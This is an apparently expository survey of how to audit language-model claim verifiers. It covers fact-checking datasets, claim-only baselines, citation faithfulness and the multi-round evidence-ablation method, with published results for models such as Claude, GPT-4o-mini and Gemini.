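# Testing whether language models judge claims from the evidence, and whether their confidence fits it

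## What a verifier does and the four ways its answer can be judged

Claim verification means deciding whether a body of text supports a statement. Journalists do this by hand when they check a politician's figures. When the task is automated, a language model receives a claim and some passages of evidence, and returns a verdict. A model in this role is a verifier, although many papers call it a judge. Sometimes a person supplies the passages, but more often a search program retrieves them from Wikipedia, a collection of research papers or the open web.

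Most verifiers return a verdict, the passages that are supposed to justify it, a sentence or two of reasons, and often a confidence level. A model can get the verdict right without having used the passage it cites, and its confidence can be accurate on average without being based on any evidence, even though readers tend to assume that the parts of an answer support one another.

### The task and its labels

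*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as a function, FC(c, S) → (l, E). The verifier takes a claim c and a set of sentences S, and returns a label l and the subset E of those sentences that it cites as evidence. One claim in the paper is "Queen is a British rock band formed in London". The verifier receives it with a numbered document in which sentence 1 supports the claim, so it should return "supported" and cite sentence 1. If someone deleted that sentence and nothing else in the document settled the matter, the label should change to "not enough evidence", even if the model already knew the claim was true.

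This formula doesn't include reasons or confidence, but working systems give both. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reproduces an experimental fact-checker's output for a sentence about strawberries. The system split the sentence into the claims that strawberries are a source of vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of the recommended daily value. For the second claim, it reported that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 g of strawberries provides 58.8 mg, with a citation for each figure. Its overall verdict was "accurate", at 95% confidence.

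"Supported" and "refuted" are directional verdicts, since they take a side. "Not enough evidence" declines to take one, and some datasets add a further label for conflicting evidence. Four datasets recur throughout this research:

- **FEVER.** Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had annotators write 185,445 claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia, and then label each one supported, refuted or not enough info.
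- **SciFact.** Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, paired 1,409 claims about scientific findings with abstracts of research papers, under the labels supports, refutes and no info.
- **VitaminC.** Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, used revisions of Wikipedia to build over 400,000 claim-evidence pairs with FEVER's three labels, in which two nearly identical sentences call for different verdicts on the same claim.
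- **AVeriTeC.** Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, took 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had investigated, and added "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" to the usual three labels.

The right label is not always obvious. Given the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer, Thorne and colleagues wanted the answer "not enough info", because a person can hold two citizenships, though many people would answer "refuted". AVeriTeC's extra label covers both claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. The rating form in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) defines the label more simply, as a claim with both supporting and refuting evidence.

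### Four questions about one answer

Suppose a verifier labels the Queen claim "supported", cites sentence 1 and reports 95% confidence. An auditor can ask whether the verdict is right, whether sentence 1 supports it, whether the verifier relied on sentence 1 to reach it, and whether 95% was the right confidence to report.

The verdict is the easiest part to grade. An evaluator compares it with the label that human annotators chose, and the share of matches is the label accuracy. That figure needs a baseline. In AVeriTeC's test set 62% of the claims are refuted, because journalists tend to pick false or misleading claims to work on, so a program that answers "refuted" every time without reading anything scores 62%. Human labels are also somewhat noisy. On the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, annotators reached 0.68 for FEVER, 0.75 for SciFact and 0.62 for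 AVeriTeC. (The three teams used different variants of the statistic, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.)

The larger problem with label accuracy is parametric knowledge, which is what a model retains from training and can use without any supplied text. Schlichtkrull and colleagues ordered AVeriTeC by date, so that a model whose training data ended before the test claims began could not have seen the answers. The test claims run from November 2020 to December 2021, but the training data of every current model extends well past that.

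A verifier can also give the right verdict but cite a passage that doesn't support it. Support depends on whether the passage establishes the claim, not on how the model used the passage. Evaluators usually check support against the gold evidence, the passages that human annotators marked as settling the claim, and give credit only when the label and citation are both right. This lowers scores. FEVER's first baseline system, which had to find its own evidence, fell from 50.91% to 31.87%. In Deng and colleagues' tests on FEVER, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 83.08% to 76.27%.

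How much the stricter score proves depends on which citations it accepts. One FEVER claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Supporting it takes two sentences from different pages, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and another identifying that county as the most populous. Thorne and colleagues required a complete set of evidence. Deng and colleagues give credit for at least one gold sentence, so a verifier that cited only the sentence about the riots would pass, although it must have got the size of the county from somewhere else. About 17% of FEVER claims need more than one sentence. The gold evidence is also incomplete. FEVER's regular annotators found only 72% of the sentences that expert annotators with no suggested time limit found, so a citation outside the gold set may still be good.

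Neither check shows what produced the verdict. A citation or stated reason is faithful if it led the model to its answer. The usual failure is post-rationalization, in which the model reaches an answer first and then attaches a citation that fits. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, point out that such a citation can be correct but unfaithful.

Whether a verifier answers from the passage or from memory matters little for a single claim that a patient reader can check against the passage. It matters more when nobody reads the passages, which is often the reason for automating the work, or when the passages are hard to judge, as with the legal and medical documents that *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives as examples. It matters most for claims newer than the model's training data. A verifier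 that answers from memory builds its track record on old facts, so an auditor can learn little from that record about what happens when the memory is missing or out of date.

Confidence has to be judged over many claims, because a single verdict can't show whether 95% was the right number. Calibration means that about 95 in 100 of the verdicts given 95% confidence are right. Discrimination means that right verdicts get higher confidence than wrong ones. Both compare confidence with correctness, without reference to the evidence. A large model would probably be right about strawberries and vitamin C without any sources, so 95% might be the right confidence for that verdict even if it didn't depend on the 40 mg and 58.8 mg figures.

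A verifier's answer can do well on one of the four measures and badly on another. For example, a verifier that relies on a mistaken document can return a false verdict and cite evidence that both supports the verdict and led to it. The error would lower only label accuracy, and it would come from the document.

### Why faithfulness needs an experiment

Wallat and colleagues illustrate post-rationalization with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model has two documents. One says that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and the other praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the first document, the output is the same whether it took the answer from that document or recalled it from training and then picked out a document that agreed.

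In a worse case, the model answers from memory and cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin". Anyone who checks whether the document supports the answer will catch that. But even a careful check of support can't distinguish the two correct citations, because the text is the same in both cases.

For this reason Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation by more than its content. Take a statement s that the model has generated, and the set A of documents that it retrieved as context. A citation of document a for statement s is faithful if

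- a is in A,
- a supports s, and
- a causally affected s.

Membership in A rules out invented references, which models without a search component commonly produce. Most earlier work measured support and called it correctness. The causal condition is new, and concerns what the model would have done if the document had been different or absent. A single run shows only what the model did with the document as it was, so testing this condition requires changing the input and running the model again.

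Observing the inside of the model does not avoid this problem. Deng and colleagues recorded which neurons were most active when a verifier worked from supplied evidence and when it worked from memory alone, and the two sets overlapped by 73.3%. But a neuron can be active during a verdict without causing it, and finding out whether it caused the verdict would again require interfering, this time with the neuron.

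For some systems, we can tell from the design, without an experiment, whether the cited documents affected the answer. In one common design, the model writes its answer first, and a separate step then searches for documents to cite. Wallat and colleagues classify these citations as unfaithful by design, since the documents could not have affected the answer.

For the rest, they derive two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the old one by another route, such as other evidence or memory. And adding irrelevant documents should leave the citation where it was, provided the answer stays the same. (Their own experiment tests the citation's stability, by planting a few words of the model's answer in a passage that does not support it.)

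Results are harder to interpret when a model can reach the same answer by another route. A model that found "Berlin" in the document and also has it in memory may still answer "Berlin" after the document is removed. It may have relied on the document the first time and on memory the second. An unchanged answer is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the model didn't rely on the document it cited. If the task forbids answering from memory, the unchanged answer is a fault regardless of how the model reached its first answer.

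### Evidence-only and truth-seeking tasks

Whether a verifier may use its memory depends on the task's purpose. In an evidence-only task, the verdict must follow from the supplied passages, even if they are false. In a truth-seeking task, the verdict is about whether the claim is true, and the verifier may discount a bad passage.

FEVER's labels depend only on the evidence. Its guidelines told annotators to use common sense but not their own world knowledge, which left Shakira's citizenship an open question. VitaminC takes the rule further. Schuster and colleagues want a model to accept the claim "Tom Hanks was honored by a president" on ordinary evidence, and to reverse its verdict when a fictional passage contradicts the claim. SciFact's labels likewise describe how a claim relates to one abstract. Wadden and colleagues did not try to label the claims true or false, because that would have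 required a systematic review by a team of experts.

A verifier that judges a claim only from the evidence still needs background knowledge to read that evidence. To match one SciFact-style claim about cardiac injury with its evidence, for example, it needs the background fact that raised levels of the protein troponin are a marker of such injury. The evidence-only rule allows knowledge that helps a verifier read the passage but excludes knowledge that replaces the passage, and the border between the two is not always sharp, as AVeriTeC shows. A second annotator had to reach the same verdict from the collected evidence alone, without seeing the original fact-check, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded claims on which the two verdicts still differed after another round. Yet they allow justifications to go beyond the evidence by common sense. If 33% of a group had been vaccinated by January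 31, an annotator may reason that 50% by February 1 is unlikely.

Research on question answering has the same split, which has made some of its vocabulary confusing. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) calls a model faithful if it answers when the context is sufficient and abstains when it is not, and treats a correct answer from insufficient context as a possible sign that the model used memory. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, propose "situated faithfulness", which means giving the correct answer whether the context is right or wrong. They score it as the average of accuracy with true contexts and accuracy with false ones. A false context cannot help a model with a question it could not answer anyway, so a model that gets 60% right unaided can score at most 80%. Under this standard, a model should answer correctly from memory when the passage is wrong.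 Both standards differ from the causal one of Wallat and colleagues, which concerns where an answer came from and leaves open whether memory was a good source for it.

Models also make opposite errors on the two kinds of task, relying on memory when they should use only the passage and on the passage when they should use memory. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established what each model took to be true by asking in several phrasings, then supplied passages that agreed with this or contradicted it. When the instructions restricted GPT-5.2, a proprietary OpenAI model, to the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with an agreeing passage. When the instructions called for memory and the passage was only a distraction, accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction. Adding an explanation to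 the contradicting passage made models rely on it more, which helped in the passage-only task and hurt in the memory task. Making models rely more on the evidence in general therefore helps only when the task is to judge from the evidence alone.

One of their examples shows how the same behavior can be judged both wrong and right. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to judge whether an answer matched a reference answer. The question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The answer being judged also said yes, and repeated its source passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. It was correct under the grading rules, but GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. This was a grading error, though rejecting the answer would be the better response to someone with a toothache.

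Only the instructions can determine which of the two standards applies. A grading prompt in *Play Favorites* (2025) says that a response may draw on the model's own knowledge if it does not contradict the context, unless the task implies that the response must rest on the context. Deng and colleagues use one prompt for checking strictly against the provided evidence and another for using general knowledge. If a prompt merely asks whether a claim is true and then lists some passages, either standard could apply, so a verifier that disregards a false passage has not violated the instructions.

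## Finding out what the model would say without evidence

The claim-only test is the simplest way to learn whether evidence matters to a verifier: remove the evidence and see what verdict the verifier gives. This test comes first in an audit because a verdict the verifier would have given without evidence can't show much about how it reads evidence.

### Running the test

This test uses the verifier's normal prompt, with the same instructions and label definitions but an empty evidence field. The first run covers every claim and offers the full set of labels, including "not enough evidence". The second run covers the same claims but offers only "supported" and "refuted", and its score counts only the claims whose correct label is one of those two. Random guessing would get half of these right on average.

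In an evidence-only task, a model that gives a directional verdict without evidence breaks the rules if it was allowed to abstain, even if the verdict is true. The forced run shows what the model can answer when it can't abstain. If a verifier abstains on nearly everything when allowed to but gets 80% right when forced to answer, it has the answers in memory and is following the instruction not to use them.

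A related experiment shows how far two such scores can diverge. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models claims about news events, along with only the reports available three days before each event. The open models Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B both scored about 45% when the correct answer was what turned out to be true. When the correct answer was instead what the early reports could establish, which was "ambiguous" for 84% of the claims, Llama scored 24% and Qwen 83%.

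The rest of the prompt has to stay the same when the evidence is removed, and in published work it often doesn't. Deng and colleagues use two prompts that differ in their instructions as well as in the evidence, so comparing them mixes the two effects. Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026), in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, found that facts from a knowledge graph raised the accuracy of two small OpenAI models by 12.67 and 9.33 points on 300 claims. But by their description, the runs with evidence also used step-by-step reasoning, which may account for some of the gain.

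A model given no evidence sometimes fails to return a usable verdict. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) had a model check legal claims against case summaries, then without them, using a similar prompt that told it to rely on its own knowledge. Without the summaries, the model often failed to answer in the requested format, which never happened with them. An auditor should count such answers separately from wrong verdicts.

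### Why the gain matters more than accuracy

The first number to report is the gain from evidence, which is accuracy with gold evidence minus accuracy on the claims alone. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) ran the forced version on five open models. On ClimateFEVER, a set of climate claims, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83% without evidence and 84% with gold evidence, a gain of 1 point. On FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER, it scored 62% without evidence and 82% with it, a gain of 20 points. Its accuracy with evidence was similar on both sets, but only the FEVEROUS result is very useful for judging whether the model can use what it reads.

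A small gain from adding evidence is ambiguous unless the claim-only score is also reported. A model that scores 83% on the claims alone can gain at most 17 points. Qwen3-32B could have gained far more on HOVER, a dataset whose claims require combining several facts, but its score rose only from 64% to 65% with the evidence.

The gain is also a net figure. A gain of four claims could mean that four verdicts improved and none got worse, or that ten improved and six got worse, so both counts are worth publishing.

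### Claude Opus 4.8 on claims alone

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared nine fact-checking methods across four datasets in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* In an additional experiment, they gave Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, the same prompt under three conditions: the claim alone, the claim with retrieved passages, and the claim with gold evidence. They used 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

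| Evidence given | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% (51 right) | 69.1% (38 right) |
| Retrieved passages | 38.1% (24 right) | 60.0% (33 right) |
| Gold evidence | 87.3% (55 right) | 70.9% (39 right) |

On AVeriTeC the gain from gold evidence is 6.3 points, which is four claims. On ClimateCheck it is one claim.

A difference of four claims is too small to establish that gold evidence helped Claude at all. In the most favorable case, exactly four verdicts went from wrong to right and none went the other way. A fair coin tossed four times lands the same way every time in one case out of eight, so even then chance would be a reasonable explanation, and more so if any verdicts moved in the other direction. The 81.0% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 89%.

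The labels are also noisy. When two Claude models rechecked 40 errors from across the study, both classified 38% of them as annotation mistakes or debatable cases. Usmanova and colleagues therefore treat gaps below about five points as noise.

The evidence for a drop with retrieved passages is much stronger. Claude got a net 27 fewer claims right on AVeriTeC, and chance would produce a loss that large less than once in a thousand tries, however the individual verdicts changed. The five-claim drop on ClimateCheck could well be chance. The retrieval method ranked documents only by the words they shared with the claim. A version that let Claude request a second search reached 47.6%, still far below its score with nothing to read.

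Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck, which seems right, but the 38.1% may not be entirely a failure of the verifier. If the passages didn't settle a claim, "not enough evidence" was the correct answer under an evidence-only rule, but it was scored as an error because the label came from better evidence. Accuracy alone can't show whether the passages misled the verifier or it followed the rule. If rule-following is part of the explanation, Claude kept to the passages even when they were poor, but answered from memory when the evidence field was empty.

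Either way, researchers should measure the gain with gold evidence before measuring it with retrieved passages, because otherwise the result depends mostly on the search program. With one retrieval method, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B gained 21.6 points on AVeriTeC and lost 24.4 on ClimateCheck. Putta and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged claims about US Supreme Court rulings with 60.0% accuracy from memory and 57.4% with web search. Both scores are close to the 56% that answering "supported" every time would have earned.

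### From wording cues to remembered facts

Classifiers were getting high scores from claims alone before chatbots. FEVER's annotators made claims by altering facts, and this left patterns in the wording that a classifier could learn. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a small language model, reached 61.5% on FEVER's three labels after training on claims without evidence. With "not enough info" left out, it reached 79.1%. RoBERTa retains some facts from pretraining, so wording may not explain all of this, but the paper attributes the problem to the artificial way the claims were written.

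*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) had already proposed a balanced test set as a solution. For a claim and its evidence, the researchers wrote an opposite claim and altered evidence to match it, then paired each claim with each version of the evidence. Each claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so a model that uses only the claim does no better than guessing. BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa, scored 85.6% on the ordinary FEVER development set and 55.1% on the balanced one, according to *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020).

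By 2023 the models knew much more. Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, asked ChatGPT to choose between two answers for each claim, without evidence. It got 82.0% right on FEVER, where always giving the more common answer would score 51.7%. On BoolQ-FV, built from search-engine questions, it got 73.1%, but always giving the more common answer would score 70.6%. On FM2, a set of claims that players of a game wrote to fool one another, it got 66.7%. Gold evidence raised the FEVER score by 12.4 points and the FM2 score by 21.8.

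Ten random Wikipedia passages lowered ChatGPT's FEVER score to 61.5%. The prompt offered only two answers, so abstention can't easily explain the drop. This makes it more likely that irrelevant text also distracted Claude.

### Three causes of a high claim-only score

The right remedy depends on why a model answers correctly without evidence. It may have learned the relevant facts in training, the wording of the claim may give the label away, or someone may have published a fact-check of that exact claim before training ended.

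Wording is the easiest to isolate. Researchers can train a classifier that only counts words, using the claims and their labels, and then test it on new claims. The classifier has no world knowledge, so anything it gets right beyond chance comes from patterns in the dataset. Usmanova and colleagues did this and reported macro-F1, which weights every label equally, however rare. The classifier beat random guessing by 6.5 points on SciFact, 13.7 on AVeriTeC, 15.0 on ClimateFEVER and 26.7 on ClimateCheck. On ClimateCheck its accuracy was 60%, while the two leading systems from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, which retrieve and read evidence, scored 37% and 40%.

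On AVeriTeC, the word counter reached a macro-F1 of 37, while Claude reached 69 from the claims alone. Wording can't plausibly explain that difference, so most of it probably comes from Claude's knowledge. On ClimateCheck, the word counter scored 59 and Claude 60, so Claude's result there could in principle come entirely from cues in the wording. Both of Claude's scores come from small samples.

The word counter had trained on thousands of labeled examples, but a general-purpose language model may never have learned a given dataset's patterns, so it won't necessarily pick up the same cues. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), classifiers trained on biomedical claims alone reached a macro-F1 of 0.547, while language models that saw only the claims reached 0.331, which suggests that they made little use of the cues in the claims.

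Remembered facts are harder to distinguish from remembered fact-checks, because a fact-check consists largely of facts. Dates help, because a model can't have memorized an article published after its training ended. But it may not recall every article published before then. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) uses fact-checks from the site PolitiFact, published from 2007 to October 2024. According to Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, 15 models working from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 in macro-F1 when asked to choose among the site's six ratings. Many of those fact-checks were presumably in the training data, yet the models often failed to reproduce their ratings.

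None of these causes is always a fault. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) defines a task in which the model must judge a claim without external evidence, so a high claim-only score is the goal. Remembered facts are also useful in a truth-seeking task. Wording cues are much harder to defend, because they come from how the dataset was built and may be absent from the claims people want checked.

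### Building claims the model cannot already answer

The obvious way to keep models from relying on memory is to test them on claims published after their training ended. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, tested how well this works on 901 claims from the last quarter of 2025. They asked each of six models to write a fact-check of every claim from memory, then measured how much the evidence in it overlapped with the evidence in the professional fact-checking article. The models reproduced enough of the evidence to pass all three measures of similarity for between 17.09% (GPT-5.2) and 29.30% (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) of the claims. These shares are approximate, because the two measures that compare meaning agreed with human judgments on 76% and 82% of a sample. Qwen's training cutoff is also unknown, so it may have seen some of the articles.

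Many new claims depend on old facts. One claim from December 2025 was that an English town had canceled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, but the town, Scarborough, had done so in 2022. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. That story was new, but a model can refute it from his birth date and the minimum age for senators.

With web search, all six models that He and colleagues tested were more accurate on the claims they could partly reconstruct from memory, by 5 to 11 points. The difference was statistically significant for four of them. Memory may not explain the whole difference, because well-documented facts may also be easier to look up. Keeping only the claims that no measure flagged for any model left 154 of the 901, and 68% of those were refuted. A date filter doesn't correct such an imbalance or remove clues in the wording.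 Some of the original claims began with phrases like "a fake video", and the researchers had to filter them out separately. A date filter also becomes outdated whenever a newer model appears, so Xu and colleagues designed their dataset for monthly updates.

They also replace real names with invented ones throughout the claim, the evidence and the background text, so that "Trump" might become "Wannetta". They then count the overturn rate, which is the share of verdicts that change, and multiply it by the loss in accuracy (or in macro-F1):

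contamination score = (score before − score after) × overturn rate × 100

A high score suggests that the model was relying on what it knew about the real people. But the score is zero if the swap corrects as many verdicts as it spoils, even if a third of all verdicts changed, so researchers should also report the overturn rate separately. After the swap, the model can still use the rest of the wording and general knowledge about what presidents or companies are likely to do. It may also recognize a famous enough story without the names.

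Pairing true claims with false ones helps control for cues in the wording. Putta and colleagues generated false counterparts to true legal claims and found that the false ones were easy to spot, because they averaged 212 characters and often contained clauses starting with "unless". A rewriting step cut the average to 108 characters and brought the style closer to that of the true claims. They also told the model that wrote the claims to leave out party names and dates. A model that knows the law can still tell which claim is true. FEVER's balanced set prevents this by presenting each claim with evidence for it and with evidence against it, but this requires evidence that is sometimes false, so it suits only tasks that ask for a judgment from the evidence alone.

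The last remedy concerns the evidence, because fact-checking articles usually state their conclusion and a verifier that receives one can copy the verdict. In the PolitiFact study, the best setup's macro-F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.90 when it received summaries of the site's own fact-checks, but much of that gain may come from reading the fact-checkers' judgment. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, found a related problem on political datasets, where models often did best when they saw the evidence but not the claim.

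Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, had GPT-4o-mini clean the fact-checking articles by deleting every sentence that named a verdict, quoted the fact-checker's conclusion or strongly implied whether the claim was true. The remaining facts are still ones that a fact-checker chose to justify a conclusion, and the deletions don't affect the model's memory or the balance of the labels. Of the 190 English claims, 181 were refuted and none were supported. Given the cleaned articles, Llama-3.1-8B scored 80% on these claims, while a program that always answered "refuted" would have scored at least 95%.

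### Knowing the answer and using it

A high claim-only score shows that the model could have answered from memory, but not that it did so when given the evidence. On AVeriTeC, for example, retrieved passages led Claude to misjudge at least 27 of the 51 claims it got right with nothing to read.

The totals imply that Claude got between 43 and 51 of the 63 claims right both alone and with gold evidence. For those claims, we can't tell from the test whether Claude used the evidence or its memory. The 4 to 12 claims that it got wrong alone but right with gold evidence are the informative ones. Even there, a passage might have prompted Claude to recall something instead of supplying the missing fact.

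An auditor should therefore keep the claim-only verdict for each claim, not just the total. Where the model was already right without the evidence, the auditor has to alter the evidence to find out whether the model used it, either by removing the cited passages in rounds or by changing what they say. The claims should be sorted by their claim-only verdicts.

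## Removing the cited evidence and asking again

One way to alter the evidence is to delete the sentences the verifier cited and ask for the verdict again. In an evidence-only task, a verifier that relied on those sentences should now answer "not enough evidence", unless the rest of the document settles the claim.

Deng and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called Fact-Ablated Evaluation (FAE). FAE deletes the sentences that the verifier chose as evidence, rather than the gold evidence, to test whether the verdict depends on the chosen sentences.

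### The procedure

1. Give the verifier the claim and the document, and record its verdict and the sentences it cites. This is round 0.
2. Delete those sentences from the document.
3. Ask about the same claim with the shortened document, and record the new verdict and citations.
4. Delete the newly cited sentences and ask again, until there have been four rounds after round 0.

In the Queen example, sentence 1 is removed after round 0, leaving nothing in the document about where the band formed. An older Llama model still kept answering "supported". Verifiers that do this may cite an unrelated sentence, no sentence, or a sentence number that doesn't exist.

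Repeating the deletion matters because a document can contain two sentences that each support a claim. If a verifier first cites one of them, then in round 1, with that sentence deleted, it should keep its verdict and cite the other. Once both are gone, it should abstain. Deng and colleagues stopped at four rounds because accuracy had leveled off by then, and further deletion often led verifiers to cite sentence numbers that didn't exist. The procedure needs five runs per claim, so they recommend it for diagnosis, not for routine large-scale scoring.

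### Three scores and a worked example

Deng and colleagues used only claims labeled supported or refuted, and compared the verdict in every round with that original label. "Accuracy" is a slightly odd word for this after round 0, because once the evidence is gone the right answer is "not enough evidence". High accuracy then means the verifier still gives the original verdict without the evidence to justify it.

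Let a_r be the accuracy in round r and R the number of the last round. The retained accuracy is g_r = a_r / a_0, and the three scores are

- **Immediate Sensitivity**, IS = 1 − g_1, the share of the initial accuracy that disappears after one deletion,
- **End-State Retention**, ER = 1 − g_R, the share that has disappeared by the last round, and
- **Ideal Offset**, IO = 1 − (a_1 + … + a_R) / R, which averages over all the rounds after the first deletion.

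Higher scores are meant to be better on all three measures. The second measure's name is misleading, because a high End-State Retention means the verifier retained little.

Suppose an invented verifier's accuracy starts at 0.80 and falls to 0.44, 0.32, 0.28 and 0.24 over successive deletions. After the first deletion it keeps 0.44 / 0.80 = 0.55 of its accuracy, so IS is 0.45. After the last it keeps 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.30, so ER is 0.70. The four later accuracies average 0.32, so IO is 0.68.

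IO is flawed because, unlike IS and ER, it depends on raw accuracy. Suppose another verifier is half as accurate throughout, scoring 0.40 at first and then 0.22, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.12 after deletion. Its accuracy falls in the same proportions, so its IS and ER are the same, but its IO rises to 0.84. A verifier that answered "not enough evidence" to every claim would get a perfect IO of 1.

This affects the published rankings. On Climate-FEVER, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite has an IO of 94.12 (the published scores are multiplied by 100) and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini has 92.80. But Gemini's starting accuracy was only 48.62%, against 65.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Dividing each model's later accuracies by its starting accuracy gives 87.9 for Gemini and 89.0 for GPT-4o-mini, which reverses the order.

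All three scores also count a switch to the opposite verdict as a success. A verifier that changes from "supported" to "refuted" when a sentence is removed loses accuracy just as one that abstains does, although the removal gave it no reason to reverse. Deng and colleagues counted these reversals and found few. The highest rate was 2.98%, for Llama-3.1-8B on SciFact, and no model exceeded 1% on FEVER. Reversals therefore barely affect their results, but an auditor testing a different verifier would have to count them again. The simplest way would be to take the claims that the verifier got right in round 0 and report how many verdicts stayed the same, how many became "not enough evidence" and how many reversed.

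### Results on FEVER

The table gives the FEVER results in percent. The accuracies after deletion are calculated from the published scores. The last two rows are versions of Llama-3.1-8B that Deng and colleagues trained further.

| Verifier | Accuracy at first | After one deletion | After four | IS | ER | IO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.08 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 43.79 | 67.85 | 62.83 |
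| GPT-4o-mini | 87.24 | 39.3 | 19.0 | 54.91 | 78.21 | 71.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.19 | 27.5 | 3.8 | 66.95 | 95.45 | 84.98 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.78 | 20.1 | 1.4 | 75.15 | 98.33 | 90.72 |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.18 | 85.8 | 85.6 | 10.75 | 11.02 | 14.36 |
| Llama, trained with REAL | 95.66 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 99.06 | 99.99 | 99.69 |

Deng and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they conclude from the first four rows that off-the-shelf verifiers rely more on parametric knowledge than on the supplied evidence. Llama did keep more than half of its accuracy after one deletion and about a third after four. But Gemini lost three quarters after one deletion and nearly all of it after four, which is close to what an evidence-only task requires. GPT-4o-mini falls in between.

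Initial accuracy is a poor guide to how sensitive a model is to deletion. GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate of the four off-the-shelf models but the second least sensitive, while Gemini was the least accurate and the most sensitive. One likely reason is that Gemini abstains more readily. Every claim in the test had a directional label, so abstaining always counted as an error in round 0 and as a success in later rounds.

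Shah deleted the sentences most similar to the claim, regardless of whether the model had cited them, and found a smaller effect for Llama-3.1-8B. At the milder of two settings, the model's accuracy on refuted English claims fell from 80.00% to 55.79%, so it kept about 70% of its original accuracy, compared with 56% after one round of FAE. Some relevant sentences stayed in the articles at that setting, so part of the remaining accuracy may still come from the evidence.

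### Evidence that survives the deletion

An unchanged verdict is a fault only if the remaining text no longer settles the claim, and FAE doesn't check this. Some evidence can remain because the model didn't cite it. Llama-3.1-8B cited 69.40% of the gold sentences on FEVER, so about three in ten were still in the documents after the first deletion. FEVER's annotators also left some good evidence unmarked, and this may remain too.

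Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, measured how often this matters. They deleted sentences from the gold evidence, ran three small trained models on what was left, and asked people whether the remaining text was still sufficient. The annotators reviewed 200 FEVER cases in which all three models had kept their verdict. In 119 of them, the remaining text was insufficient. In the other 81, the verdict was still justified because the deleted sentence was irrelevant (61 cases) or the rest of the text repeated it (20 cases). About 40% of the apparent failures on FEVER were therefore justified verdicts, compared with 22% on HOVER.

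Those percentages don't carry over directly to FAE, since the researchers deleted gold sentences whether or not a model had relied on them. FAE repeatedly deletes every sentence the verifier cites, so less evidence should remain. This makes ER a more trustworthy sign than IS that a verdict depends on something other than the evidence. On short documents, though, four rounds may leave almost no text, and a high ER then shows only that the verifier abstains when it has almost nothing to read.

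Deleting a phrase makes it clearer which detail is missing. In an example from Atanasova and colleagues, the claim is that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005, and the evidence refutes it by dating the discovery to 1935. Without the words "in 1935", the sentence no longer refutes the claim. Across their datasets, when a deletion made the evidence insufficient, the models correctly judged it insufficient in 63% of cases where a date was missing, but in only 21% where an adverb was.

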